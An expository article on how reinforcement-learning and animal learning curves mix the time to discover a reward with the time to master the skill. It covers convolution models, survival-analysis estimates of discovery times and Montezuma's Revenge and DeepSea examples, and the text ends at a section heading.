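# Learning curves that mix discovering the reward with mastering the skill

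## What a learning curve measures when the learner is not told the goal

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Psychologists plot a rat's share of correct choices in a maze against the number of trials. Engineers plot a program's score in a video game against the number of frames played. Both tend to read the steepness of the curve as the speed of learning. This is fairly safe when the learner knows the goal from the start, but much less safe when it has to discover the goal by acting.

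Suppose a program plays a game in which only one event scores, and it is worth 100 points. On a plot, the program's average score appears to stay at zero for 80 million frames, then climbs to nearly 100 within the next few million. Perhaps the program never reached the scoring event in those 80 million frames, then reached it by luck and had little left to learn. Or perhaps it reached the event in the first million frames and many times afterwards, but improved so slowly that for most of its training it succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. That success rate raises the average by a tenth of a point, too little to see on an axis that runs to 100. Because the program learns from each success, it improves faster as successes become more frequent, so the visible rise comes late and looks abrupt.

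A long search delays *discovery*, the learner's first contact with the reward or with evidence of what earns it, while slow improvement delays *mastery*, the growth of reliable, efficient performance after discovery. Either delay can produce the same curve. Averaging over several learners makes the two delays even harder to tell apart, because the average at any moment is the share of learners that have found the reward multiplied by the average performance of those learners.

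### Agents, episodes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) sets out the usual terms. The program is the *agent*, and the world it acts in is its *environment*. At each time step the agent takes an *action* and receives the environment's current state and a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. An *episode* is one attempt from a starting position to an end, such as a game that lasts until the player has lost every life. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted.

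The agent receives rewards but no description of the task. The field assumes that a designer can express any goal as a sum of rewards for the agent to maximise. In Sasikumar's example, a racing game, the designer subtracts a little reward at every time step to give the agent an incentive to finish quickly, but the agent isn't told what the subtraction is for. The agent in this game gets feedback constantly, whereas a *sparse reward* is so rare that a learner acting at random seldom or never receives it. The agent may then act for a very long time with no sign that any behaviour is better than any other.

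To find out which actions bring reward, an agent must sometimes explore, trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest, instead of exploiting what it already knows. The simplest way to mix exploration and exploitation is *epsilon-greedy* action selection, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the best action it knows with probability 1 − ε (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, after which the epsilon-greedy agent chose at random one time in a hundred. Until an agent has found a reward, it has no real basis for the other ninety-nine choices either, and the method does not steer it towards places it has not yet been.

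A *run* is one complete training of an algorithm from one random starting point. It is also called a *seed*, after the number that starts the random generator. The usual published curve plots return against frames, steps or episodes, with the return averaged over recent episodes and then over runs (Ali Taïga and colleagues averaged five). In the standard Atari set-up, each chosen action repeats for four frames, so the common training budget of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions. The curve does not show when any single run first received a reward.

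### Animals have to find out too

A laboratory animal is in much the same position, because the experimenter cannot explain the task to it. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe instrumental conditioning as learning the relations among a stimulus, a response and an outcome. These terms correspond closely to those of reinforcement learning. The stimulus is part of the state, the response is the action, the outcome is the reward, a trial is a short episode, and one animal is one run. In one of their tasks, a mouse hears one of two tones. Licking after the first tone brings water, and licking after the second brings a time-out. The mouse has to lick before it can learn that licking can bring water, and learning curves for such tasks typically span hundreds or thousands of trials.

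Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, used a task that required a longer search. Their maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which held a water port. Ten thirsty mice could walk in from their home cage, with no hint that the maze contained water. All ten found the port in under 2,000 seconds and fewer than 17 visits. The researchers plotted the length of each walk from the entrance to the water against the number of rewards the mouse had already received, so the horizontal axis excludes the initial search. The rate of wrong turns fell to about 37% of its starting value after about ten rewards.

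One of these mice found the water after 75 seconds in the maze, but its rate of collecting rewards did not jump until 1,380 seconds, when it increased fivefold. Someone who saw only the reward rate over time might think the mouse had taken 23 minutes to find the water.

### Montezuma's Revenge up to the first key

The standard example of a sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player guides a figure through a labyrinth of rooms. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a triangle, and the figure starts at the top. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that the player collects keys to open doors, avoids death traps, and can add to the score by picking up gems and killing enemies with a sword. To pass the level, the player must collect at least three of its four keys and visit at least 15 rooms.

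Most of the difficulty already appears in the first room. To reach a key, the figure has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. Walking off a platform or touching the skull kills the figure. The key brings the first points of the game, so an agent that falls from the first platform scores the same as one that dies just below the key. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) breaks the route into instructions and notes that an agent that has completed the first seven still has no reward. After taking the key, the player must go back almost to the start, where the key will open either of two doors, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains.

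The 2017 experiment also ran A3C, a widely used learning algorithm, on the unmodified game. After 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, it still consistently scored zero. That score does not show whether the agent ever reached the key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that a player pressing buttons uniformly at random reaches the key about once in half a million steps. At that rate, a random player would have reached it about a hundred times in 50 million decisions. A3C does not keep playing uniformly at random, so it may have reached the key far less often, or never.

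Programs can now play the game very well. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) report in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that their trained policies average 196,312 points. The game is still a useful example because finding the first reward is so clearly separate from learning to repeat it.

### Knowing the task and carrying it out

*Task identification* is working out which task, rule or goal is in force. *Task execution* is carrying out a task that the learner already knows. These terms overlap with discovery and mastery but are not equivalent to them. Discovery and mastery are periods separated by an event, and an experimenter with a good log can tell when that event happened. Identification and execution are kinds of work, and the experimenter usually has to infer from behaviour which one is holding the learner back.

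An agent that reaches the key through a lucky series of jumps has discovered the reward but has hardly identified the task, because any of the many actions that came before the points might have been responsible for them. During the period of mastery, the agent is therefore still partly identifying the task.

A person can learn the goal from a written description before touching the controls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes the game as getting through a maze of chambers to the treasure while avoiding deadly creatures and collecting valuables and tools. Reading this also counts as discovery because it gives evidence of what earns reward, even though the player has yet to score any points and still has to practice the jump over the skull.

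A learner can fail to perform a task long after it has identified the goal. Moore and Kuchibhotla note that late in a session, when a trained mouse is no longer thirsty, it begins to ignore the tone that signals water. A learner may also have to identify the goal again. Even an agent that walks well and has long experience of mazes has to search for the goal whenever someone moves it.

### What goes wrong when the two parts are confused

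Researchers have often judged new exploration methods by their scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but a score can rise for reasons unrelated to exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several methods that pay the agent an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They attached each bonus to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each for 200 million frames. Most of the claimed progress disappeared, and an older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen a situation, matched the newer ones at 5,000 points. Methods first published with a weaker learner scored higher than originally reported, mostly because Rainbow is a better learner.

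The ranking on Montezuma's Revenge did not hold on other games. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy. The researchers suspected that earlier gains on these games had come from learning more effectively from rewards and had been wrongly attributed to exploration. Their own ranking also warrants caution, because they ran Random Network Distillation, one of the newer bonuses, without additional techniques that its inventors had found critical.

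Measuring search directly avoids some of the confusion between discovering the reward and mastering the skill. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) recorded which rooms an agent had entered, which is evidence about exploration regardless of the agent's score. After 50 million frames, the agent with an exploration bonus had seen 15 rooms and the agent without one had seen two.

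Comparisons between species run into a similar problem. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes experiments in which animals learned a long series of problems, each requiring a choice between two objects. Monkeys went from about 65% correct on the second trial of a new problem to about 98% after some 60 problems, while rats reached only about 75% after 78. When other researchers gave rats smells to tell apart instead of objects, the rats improved at a pace that rivalled the monkeys'. The earlier gap reflected the rats' eyesight rather than their intelligence. Eyesight is a different factor from the search for a reward, but both make it a mistake to treat the slope of a learning curve as a measure of ability.

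According to *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, mice that differed widely in how fast they became expert on rewarded trials had learned the task at nearly the same speed, as measured on trials without reward. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that mice learned a thousand times faster in their labyrinth than in standard two-choice tasks. A study that tested one species in the labyrinth and another in a two-choice task would therefore mostly measure differences between the tasks rather than between the species.

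When humans and machines are compared, instructions give the humans an advantage. If both learning curves start at the first frame of play, the agent's curve includes the time it spent discovering that keys matter, which a person can be told in a sentence. The total fairly measures how much play each needs, but it is a poor measure of how much each learns from a success.

The most harmful confusion is about whether to fix exploration or optimization. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares an agent to someone learning to build houses, who may never find a good design, or may find one and be unable to build it again. Two algorithms can get the same score for these different reasons. Berseth compared the average return of the learned policy with the best 5% of the agent's episodes. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average stayed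 near zero while the best episodes were far higher. Adding an exploration bonus raised the returns but widened the gap between the average and the best episodes.

The best 5% of any set of varying results beats the average, so some gap is inevitable. Still, more exploration will not fix the problem for an agent that keeps collecting rewards but fails to learn from them. A better way of learning from rewards helps only after the agent has received one.

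Mhammedi and Cohan's method separated discovering the reward from mastering the skill. They first searched for rewarding routes without learning a policy, saving game states and restarting from the most promising ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search took 400 million frames per run. Then they trained policies on what the search had found. Although the game is known mainly for how hard its rewards are to discover, discovery took far fewer frames than training when the search could restart from saved states.

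## Splitting a learning curve into discovery and mastery

Suppose that many runs of one algorithm look for the same reward. Let f(s) be the probability density of the time to first reward, so that f(s) ds is the share of runs that discover the reward between time s and a moment later, s + ds. Let g(u) be the average performance of a run u steps after its discovery, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let every run score zero until then. At time t, a run that found the reward at time s has had t − s steps in which to improve, so on average it performs at g(t − s). Adding up over all the discovery times before t gives the mean learning curve:

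m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) g(t − s) ds

This operation is a convolution. If some runs would never find the reward, f adds up to less than 1, and the mean curve levels off below full performance. Splitting a published mean curve is difficult because it gives only m, while the formula has two unknown functions, f and g.

### Two cases with the same mean

In case A, each run jumps to full skill the moment it discovers the reward, so g is always 1. Discovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 million steps, so a run that is still searching has the same chance of finding the reward at every step. The mean curve is the share of runs that have found the reward by time t, which is 1 − e^(−t/10) with t in millions of steps.

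In case B, every run finds the reward at once and then improves slowly, with g(u) = 1 − e^(−u/10). All runs start improving at time zero, so the mean curve is g, again 1 − e^(−t/10). Both mean curves pass 39% at 5 million steps, 63% at 10 million and 86% at 20 million.

Both cases average 63%, but the scores are distributed differently across runs. In case A the outcomes are bimodal, with 63% of runs performing perfectly and the rest scoring nothing. In case B every run performs at 63%. An engineer who trains ten copies in case A and keeps the first to succeed waits 1 million steps on average instead of 10 million. In case B the ten copies improve together, so nine of them waste computation.

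Less extreme cases are ambiguous too. If discovery takes 2 million steps on average and mastery then follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 8 million, swapping the two figures leaves the mean curve unchanged, and it passes 62% at 10 million steps either way. This is because a g that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has the same mathematical form as the distribution of a second waiting time, and the convolution is the distribution of the two waits added together. The area between the mean curve and the line of perfect performance therefore gives the total average delay, which is 10 million steps in all these examples, but not how much of that delay comes from discovery and how much from mastery.

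Looking at individual runs helps only if there is enough information about each. Suppose an episode can only succeed or fail, and the experimenter tests each run on one episode at 10 million steps. About 63% of the runs succeed in both case A and case B, so the experimenter needs several episodes from the same run to tell the cases apart.

### The same problem in the psychology of memory

Psychologists ran into this ambiguity in the 1960s, in experiments on paired-associate learning. The subject sees a stimulus, such as a Greek letter, picks a response from a short list, and then hears the correct answer. Nobody has to search for a reward here, but the arithmetic is the same. Calfee, Atkinson and Shelton (1964), in *Mathematical Models for Verbal Learning*, compared two accounts of what happens to a single item. In the incremental account, each correction removes a fixed fraction θ of the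 remaining chance of error. In the all-or-none account, each correction has a probability a of fixing the item in memory for good, and until that happens the subject only guesses. If r is the chance of guessing right, the probability of a correct answer on trial n is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹

in the incremental account, and the all-or-none account gives the same expression with a in place of θ. When a equals θ, the mean curves coincide. Calfee and colleagues likened the incremental process to turning the knob of a variable resistor and the all-or-none process to throwing a two-position switch.

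The accounts differ in the chance of an error immediately after another error. If learning is incremental, that chance falls from trial to trial. If it is all-or-none, the chance stays constant, because an error on any trial proves that the item is still unlearned and the subject has made no progress on it.

In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) had 29 people learn which of two numbers went with each of ten pairs of consonants. The all-or-none model came closer to the data than the incremental one on 17 of 19 statistics. Bower then pooled these results with those of 47 other subjects and counted the further errors people made on an item after getting it wrong on a given trial. This number stayed nearly constant over the first six trials, whereas the incremental model predicted that it would shrink by about a quarter with each trial.

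Later results fit the all-or-none model less well. In another experiment, with three possible responses, Calfee and colleagues found that the chance of a repeated error did decline somewhat, and they added a short-term memory from which items can be lost. Jamison writes in *Learning and the structure of information* that the all-or-none model does less well when there are more than two responses, though still better than the incremental one. Jamison also describes a two-phase model that Norman proposed in 1964. It assumes no learning up to some trial, which is close to the split between discovery and mastery.

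A smooth curve from a single learner doesn't rule out sudden discoveries either. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, considers a learner that meets K equally common situations at random and masters each one the first time it comes up. After t encounters, the probability that the next situation is already familiar is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵗ, or about 1 − e^(−t/K). With K equal to 10 million and one encounter per step, this gives the same curve as cases A and B. Here every run rises smoothly, even though all its progress comes in sudden steps, because each step is tiny. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur and can't be used to judge the learner's internal structure. The model is a crude picture of a neural network, since nothing learned in one situation carries over to another, but the warning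 against inferring mechanisms from curves doesn't depend on that simplification.

### Where the assumptions fail

Case A gives a searching run the same chance of discovery at every step. That would hold for a program that didn't change until its first reward, but most reinforcement-learning programs update their networks throughout training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how much these updates alter behaviour in DQN, a standard Atari learning algorithm, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). A single update changed the action the program rated highest in about 10% of game states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000.

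This churn turned out to be a form of exploration. In many games, the program still learned well when the researchers limited its random actions to the first 2% of training. When they also had it choose actions using a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. The convolution formula can accommodate this, because f may have any shape. But f then depends on both the search and the learning algorithm, so changing only how the network learns may also shift the discovery times.

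It is a more serious problem if mastery depends on when discovery happened. The formula then needs a g with two arguments:

m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) g(t − s, s) ds

There is good reason to expect such a dependence in neural networks. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, saved agents' networks at several points in training and trained each for 50,000 steps to fit a new, randomly generated target. In most games, the later networks did modestly worse. The researchers also measured how easily a network could tell game states apart by adjusting only its last layer. This ability declined consistently where rewards were sparse, sometimes until the network represented almost every state alike. One run on a sparse-reward version of Pong began to learn only after its network had recovered from such a collapse. A run that finds the reward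 late may therefore also learn from it slowly, and a reader of the mean curve would mistake that slow learning for a longer search.

Lyle and colleagues raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge by preserving the network's initial flexibility, without any special exploration method. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports that agents with an exploration bonus earned more reward on the game when their training included a method to counter loss of flexibility. Neither result shows by itself that agents learn more slowly after discovering the reward late, because a flexible network may also find rewards sooner. In some tasks, they could even learn faster, if a long search teaches them to move skilfully before they find any reward.

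Separating discovery from mastery is harder when a task contains more than one thing to discover, as many do. Bjork (1968) discusses the idea that complex learning consists of several all-or-none processes, in sequence or at the same time, and cites a model of avoidance behaviour with two successive steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has found the first key gets few chances to discover the rewards beyond it until it can fetch the key reliably. The time of the second discovery therefore depends on how well the agent has mastered the first task.

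Earlier discoveries can also get in the way of later ones. Sasikumar reports that an agent that found a reward in a dead end kept getting stuck there for several episodes. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* describes a subtler trap in the first level, where the player must save two of the keys for the third-to-last room. An agent that habitually uses every key as soon as it can cannot finish the level, however well it plays otherwise. A single f and g can describe the time to the first key and the improvement in fetching it, but for the whole game, each reward needs its own pair, and the pairs aren't independent.

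### A plateau without a moment of discovery

Even with a single goal, a long flat stretch in a learning curve can end without a discovery. *Spatial but not temporal reward sparsity drives slow policy learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. An agent moves through a space of D dimensions, choosing a velocity at every time step of an episode. The sum of its movements determines where it ends up. It receives a large reward only if it ends close to a target, and it receives a small penalty for effort. The agent learns the average velocity for each time step and explores by adding a fixed amount of random noise to those averages. The learning rule, REINFORCE, shifts the averages towards actions that came before high returns.

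In the simplest version the target stays in one place. Let d be the distance from the target to the agent's average endpoint, and let 1/√β be the effective width of the target, which grows with the size of the rewarded region and with the exploration noise. Vastola and Rajan define the *hitting probability* (strictly, a probability density) as

p = (β/2π)^(D/2) e^(−E/2), where E = βd²

The error E is the squared distance in units of the target's effective width. If the cost of effort is negligible, the error shrinks according to

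dE/dt = −C E e^(−E/2)

where C is a constant that combines the learning rate, the size of the reward and the width of the target. The exponential factor comes from the hitting probability, because an agent that rarely hits the target receives little information about which way to move.

When E is well below 1, the agent hits the target often and the exponential factor is close to 1. The error then decays exponentially, and the time to reach a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the initial error. Vastola and Rajan call this the *dense reward regime*. When E is well above 1, the agent is in the *sparse reward regime*, and the time needed to learn is approximately

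(2/C) e^(E₀/2) / E₀

where E₀ is the initial error. Learning time is thus roughly exponential in the initial error.

With time measured in units that make C = 1, an agent that starts at E = 10 needs about 40 units to bring the error down to 1. An agent that starts at E = 20, only 1.4 times as far from the target, needs about 2,490. Reducing the error from 1 to 0.01 then takes just 5 more. For over 99% of its training, the second agent's expected reward from the target is less than a tenth of the maximum, and it rises sharply only near the end. Halfway through, it has risen from 0.005% of the maximum to 0.01%, a change too small to see on a plot.

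The model has no discovery event, although this looks like a long search followed by one. Vastola and Rajan let the number of episodes go to infinity and shrink each update in proportion, so that all the randomness averages out. Every agent with the same starting point follows the same smooth path, improving a little at every moment. In the convolution formula, discovery happens at time zero and the entire delay is in g. The approximation is reasonable when a real learner collects many rewards during the flat stretch. When the expected number of rewards in that stretch is below one, chance determines when learning begins, and the moment of discovery matters again.

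After the agent has learned to reach the target, it still has to learn to get there with less effort. Reward from the target depends only on the endpoint, so the agent at first takes a crooked path, with velocities that differ from step to step. The penalty on effort then gradually evens out the velocities and straightens the path. This refinement can take much longer than the final approach to the target if the penalty is small, but it is still exponentially fast and has no plateau of its own. Extra spatial dimensions add to the exponential delay because the agent can miss the target along each one, but extra time steps in an episode do not.

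Vastola and Rajan also show that the agent can avoid much of the delay by exploring more widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance. Exploration can also widen without a deliberate schedule. If the target moves from episode to episode and the agent sees cues to its position, the agent's response to the cues can temporarily get worse. This scatters its endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often. Learning then raises the chance of success before the agent succeeds regularly, which cannot happen with a fixed search process.

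The model also makes it harder to draw conclusions from differences between runs. An agent that starts at E = 22 is only 5% farther away than one that starts at E = 20, but takes about 2.4 times as long. Runs with slightly different starting points would therefore rise abruptly at widely scattered times, much like those of the lucky and unlucky searchers in case A.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found a way to tell luck from slow progress. They trained networks to work out whether a few bits in a longer random string contained an odd or even number of ones, without telling them which bits mattered. The networks received the correct answer to every example, so this was not reinforcement learning, but their error still stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Random search would succeed most often at the very start, because each attempt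 has the same chance of success and later attempts happen only if the earlier ones fail. The researchers saw no early successes in a million trials. When they retrained networks from the same initial state on different random examples, the drop came at nearly the same time. The networks had been improving steadily before the drop, without any visible change in their error.

Vastola and Rajan don't claim that their model covers every environment. In their model, the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next, its policy is linear, and each time step has its own parameters. The finding that longer episodes cause no exponential delay probably doesn't apply to Montezuma's Revenge, where one misstep can be fatal.

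Sharing parameters can create further plateaus. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied a one-step task in which a learner sees one of several contexts and must choose the matching action. If u is the chance of success in a context, the learning signal contains a factor of u(1 − u), compared with 1 − u for a learner that receives the right answer every time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the first factor is about 0.001 and the second is 0.999. Because the contexts shared some parameters, progress in one could hold back another. With eight contexts, the learners typically went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Giving each context its own network removed the problem, and so did choosing actions uniformly at random during training. A learning curve that climbs in steps may therefore come from a series of discoveries,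 or from skills that interfere with one another in a shared network after the learner has received a reward for each.

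## Recording the first reward and what happens after it

A mean learning curve omits the discovery times, but an experimenter can easily record them during training. Each run's log should include the steps at which the agent received its first, second and third rewards, and the step at which the run ended. The first reward marks discovery. The next two give an early sign of mastery, because an agent that is learning from its rewards should reach them again faster than it found the first one.

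Logging the first reward when it occurs is safer than looking for it later in average scores, where one success among hundreds of failed episodes can be invisible. The log also needs a definition of "first reward" that excludes exploration bonuses and small penalties for each move, since such a penalty may make the reward non-zero on the first step. If a game has several rewards, each needs its own log entries.

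The experimenter should also run a policy that picks every action uniformly at random for the same number of episodes, and repeat the run many times. This takes little compute because there is no network to train, and it shows how often a player would find the reward without learning anything.

Two plots can then replace the mean curve. One shows the share of runs that have found the reward by each time. The other is an *aligned curve*, which shows the performance of those runs with time measured from each run's first reward. Together they estimate the two functions that the convolution formula combines.

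### Runs that end without a reward

Suppose ten runs each have a budget of 10 million steps. Five find the reward, at 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7 million steps, and the other five reach 10 million without finding it. These last five are *censored runs*, meaning the experimenter knows only a lower bound on their discovery times.

The five successful runs took 3.2 million steps on average. This average makes an algorithm look faster than it is when its slow runs fail outright, and it depends on the budget. If the experimenter had stopped every run at 3 million steps, only three would have succeeded, and their average would have been 1.7 million. Entering 10 million for each unrewarded run gives an average of 6.6 million. The experimenter can report this as the average time spent searching within the budget, which statisticians call a restricted mean, but it underestimates the average discovery time.

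Estimating the average discovery time requires an assumption about what would have happened after 10 million steps. In the exponential model from case A, the best estimate is the total search time of all runs divided by the number of discoveries. The successful runs searched for a total of 16 million steps and the others for a total of 50 million, so the estimate is 66 / 5 = 13.2 million, about four times the successful runs' average. With only five discoveries, this estimate is imprecise, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 6 million to about 41 million. The estimate also assumes that the unrewarded runs are still as likely to find the reward as they were at the start. If some have settled into behavior that can never reach the reward, the true average is infinite.

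The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, a standard tool for survival times in medicine, avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. At each discovery time tᵢ, let dᵢ be the number of runs that find the reward and nᵢ the number still searching just before. The estimated share of runs still searching at time t is the product

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all discovery times tᵢ ≤ t

In the example the factors are 9/10, 7/9, 6/7 and 5/6, so the share falls to 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The discovery curve is 1 − S(t).

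Simple counting gives the same answer here because all the unrewarded runs stopped at the same time. The estimate becomes useful when runs stop at different times. If one of the unrewarded runs had crashed at 3 million steps, it would count among the searchers at 1 and 2 million but not afterwards. The last two factors would then be 5/6 and 4/5, so the estimated share of discoverers at 7 million would be 53%. Dropping the crashed run would give 56%, and treating it as if it had searched to the end would give 50%.

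The calculation assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its chance of finding the reward. If an engineer stops runs because they look hopeless, the discovery curve will be too high. The estimate also doesn't extend past the end of the data. In the example, the curve reaches one half at 7 million steps and stays there, so even the median is barely determined.

*Too much information* (2022) applies this method to programs that solve logical formulas and are stopped at a time limit. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies it to the time that trained robot policies take to move an object from one bin to another, and keeps episodes that end without a success. Attempts that run out of time count as censored. Unrecoverable failures, such as an item lost outside the robot's workspace, count as taking infinitely long, so the curve levels off below 100%.

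A training run stuck in a useless routine is more like the lost item than the time-out, but it may still recover, as one of Lyle and colleagues' Pong runs did.

Arkhangelskiy also gives a reason to publish the whole curve rather than one number taken from it. When two curves cross, the ranking of the policies can depend on which number is used. One of the four robot policies ranked third by restricted mean time but first by its chance of beating a human operator's time.

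### Curves that start at the first reward

Rosenberg and colleagues' aligned plot of the mice's walks included every animal, because every mouse found the water. In the ten-run example, an aligned plot would include only the five runs that found the reward. Those five may have found it because they happened to start with useful habits, which could also make them learn faster afterwards than the other five would have.

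Comparing the aligned curves of two algorithms is therefore risky. If algorithm X finds the reward in all its runs and algorithm Y finds it only in the most favourable third of its runs, Y's curve may be steeper even though Y would learn no faster than X from the same starting points.

The five runs also have unequal time left after discovery: 9, 8, 8, 6 and 3 million steps. Suppose the four runs that found the reward earlier soon level off at 90% success and the last one at 30%. The aligned average then stays at 78% until 3 million steps after discovery, when the last run ends and the average jumps to 90% even though no run has improved. Ending the plot at that point, the longest period all five runs cover, avoids the jump. A better solution is to train every run for a fixed period after its first reward, regardless of the original budget.

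The plot should exclude the episode in which a run first finds the reward, because every run succeeds in that episode by definition. A curve that includes it starts at 100% and then drops, which looks like forgetting.

Aligning learning curves at the first reward, and plotting runs that found it early separately from runs that found it late, can show whether the late runs also learn from the reward more slowly, as they would if their networks had lost flexibility. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

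### Discovery and final success in DeepSea

DeepSea is a small diagnostic task that is hard to solve by random search. In the version from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. The reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to move right at every step to reach it. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square but stays fixed throughout training. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and moves left carry none, so until the agent finds the reward, its only feedback favors moving left. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward in an episode with probability 2⁻ᴺ.

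How quickly this becomes infeasible depends on the search strategy. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an agent that moves right wherever it knows how and acts at random elsewhere. It needs at most N episodes, because in each one it learns the right move for at least one more square. That strategy works only in this task, but general methods can also reach the goal at large depths. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), 99 of 100 runs reached the goal at depth 250 within a million episodes.

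Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested three learners that search less systematically: DQN; A2C, a close relative of A3C; and Disco103 (Disco), whose learning rule came from an automated search instead of a human designer. Luo trained each learner 15 times at each of three depths (12, 14 and 16), for 135 runs in total, and also ran 100 random-policy campaigns at each depth. Each run and campaign lasted about 12,000 episodes. Luo recorded when each first reached the goal, and separately measured success over the final part of training.

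| Learner | Depth 12: found | Final success | Depth 14: found | Final success | Depth 16: found | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 15 of 15 | 0.889 | 12 of 15 | 0 | 5 of 15 | 0 |
| Disco | 11 of 15 | 0.517 | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| DQN | 13 of 15 | 0.737 | 5 of 15 | 0.078 | 3 of 15 | 0 |
| Random policy | 100 of 100 | 0 | 75 of 100 | 0 | 32 of 100 | 0 |

At depth 14, A2C found the reward in most of its runs but had a final success of zero. A reader who saw only final success would think A2C had never found the reward.

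Luo's success figures drop the three best and three worst of the 15 runs and average the middle nine, so a figure of zero is possible even when up to three runs succeeded. DQN's 0.078 at depth 14 is also better than it looks. Only five DQN runs found the reward there, and the best three are excluded, so the whole 0.078 must come from the other two. That is possible only if at least four of the five were succeeding in a third or more of their final episodes. DQN seldom found the reward at depth 14, but the runs that did usually kept earning it. Most A2C runs found the reward and then failed to keep earning it.

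A companion experiment, with separate runs at five depths from 8 to 16, supports the same conclusion. At depth 14, DQN found the reward in five runs and solved the task in four, while A2C found the reward in seven runs but solved the task in none.

Random play found the reward more often than Disco or DQN did at all three depths. For Disco, the gap at each depth is too large to be explained by chance. Only A2C found the reward about as often as random play did.

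The companion experiment suggests why. At depth 16, Disco and DQN had learned from the small penalties for moving right to avoid the only direction that led to the reward. An agent that acts at random moves right half the time and incurs penalties of 0.005 per episode. A2C's average return at the end of training was −0.0049, so it was still acting almost at random. DQN's was −0.00025, which is what an agent gets if it moves left except when acting at random, as DQN did for 5% of its actions. Disco's was −0.00005, which corresponds to moving right about once in 200 moves. The exponential model's assumption of a constant chance of discovery is badly wrong for a run in which the agent has learned to avoid moving right.

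A2C's failure to learn from its discoveries is also less damning because it probably made so few. If 75% of random campaigns succeed at least once, the average campaign contains only about 1.4 successes. A2C acted much like a random policy, so most of its runs at depth 14 probably had one or two successful episodes in 12,000. A2C also uses each batch of experience once and discards it, while DQN stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. That may be why DQN learned more from its few discoveries, although Luo did not vary storage in DeepSea.

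The random campaigns found the reward more often than theory predicts. If each episode succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, the chance of at least one success in 12,000 episodes is 95% at depth 12, 52% at depth 14 and 17% at depth 16. In practice, 100, 75 and 32 of 100 campaigns succeeded, which is much closer to the 99.7%, 77% and 31% expected if the task required one fewer move. Luo notes that the environment as implemented differs from the idealised model. With a calculated baseline instead of a measured one, A2C would have appeared to find the reward more often than chance.

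The method of logging may matter too. In the companion experiment, Luo counted a reward as found if any positive return appeared in a log written every 40 training iterations. For DQN, this gave the same counts as the event log at depths 12, 14 and 16. For A2C, it gave 13, 7 and 2 runs at those depths, compared with 15, 12 and 5 in the event log. Some of that difference may be chance, since the counts come from different runs, but such a log would miss isolated successes like A2C's.

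Luo also tried a version of Disco with a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. At depth 14, this version found the reward in seven runs and solved the task in one, while the original found it in four and solved the task in two. At depth 8, both versions found the reward in every run, but the version with the bonus solved the task in nine of 15 runs and the original in all 15. The version with the bonus also used a different learning rate, so the bonus may not be the only cause.

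### The second and third rewards

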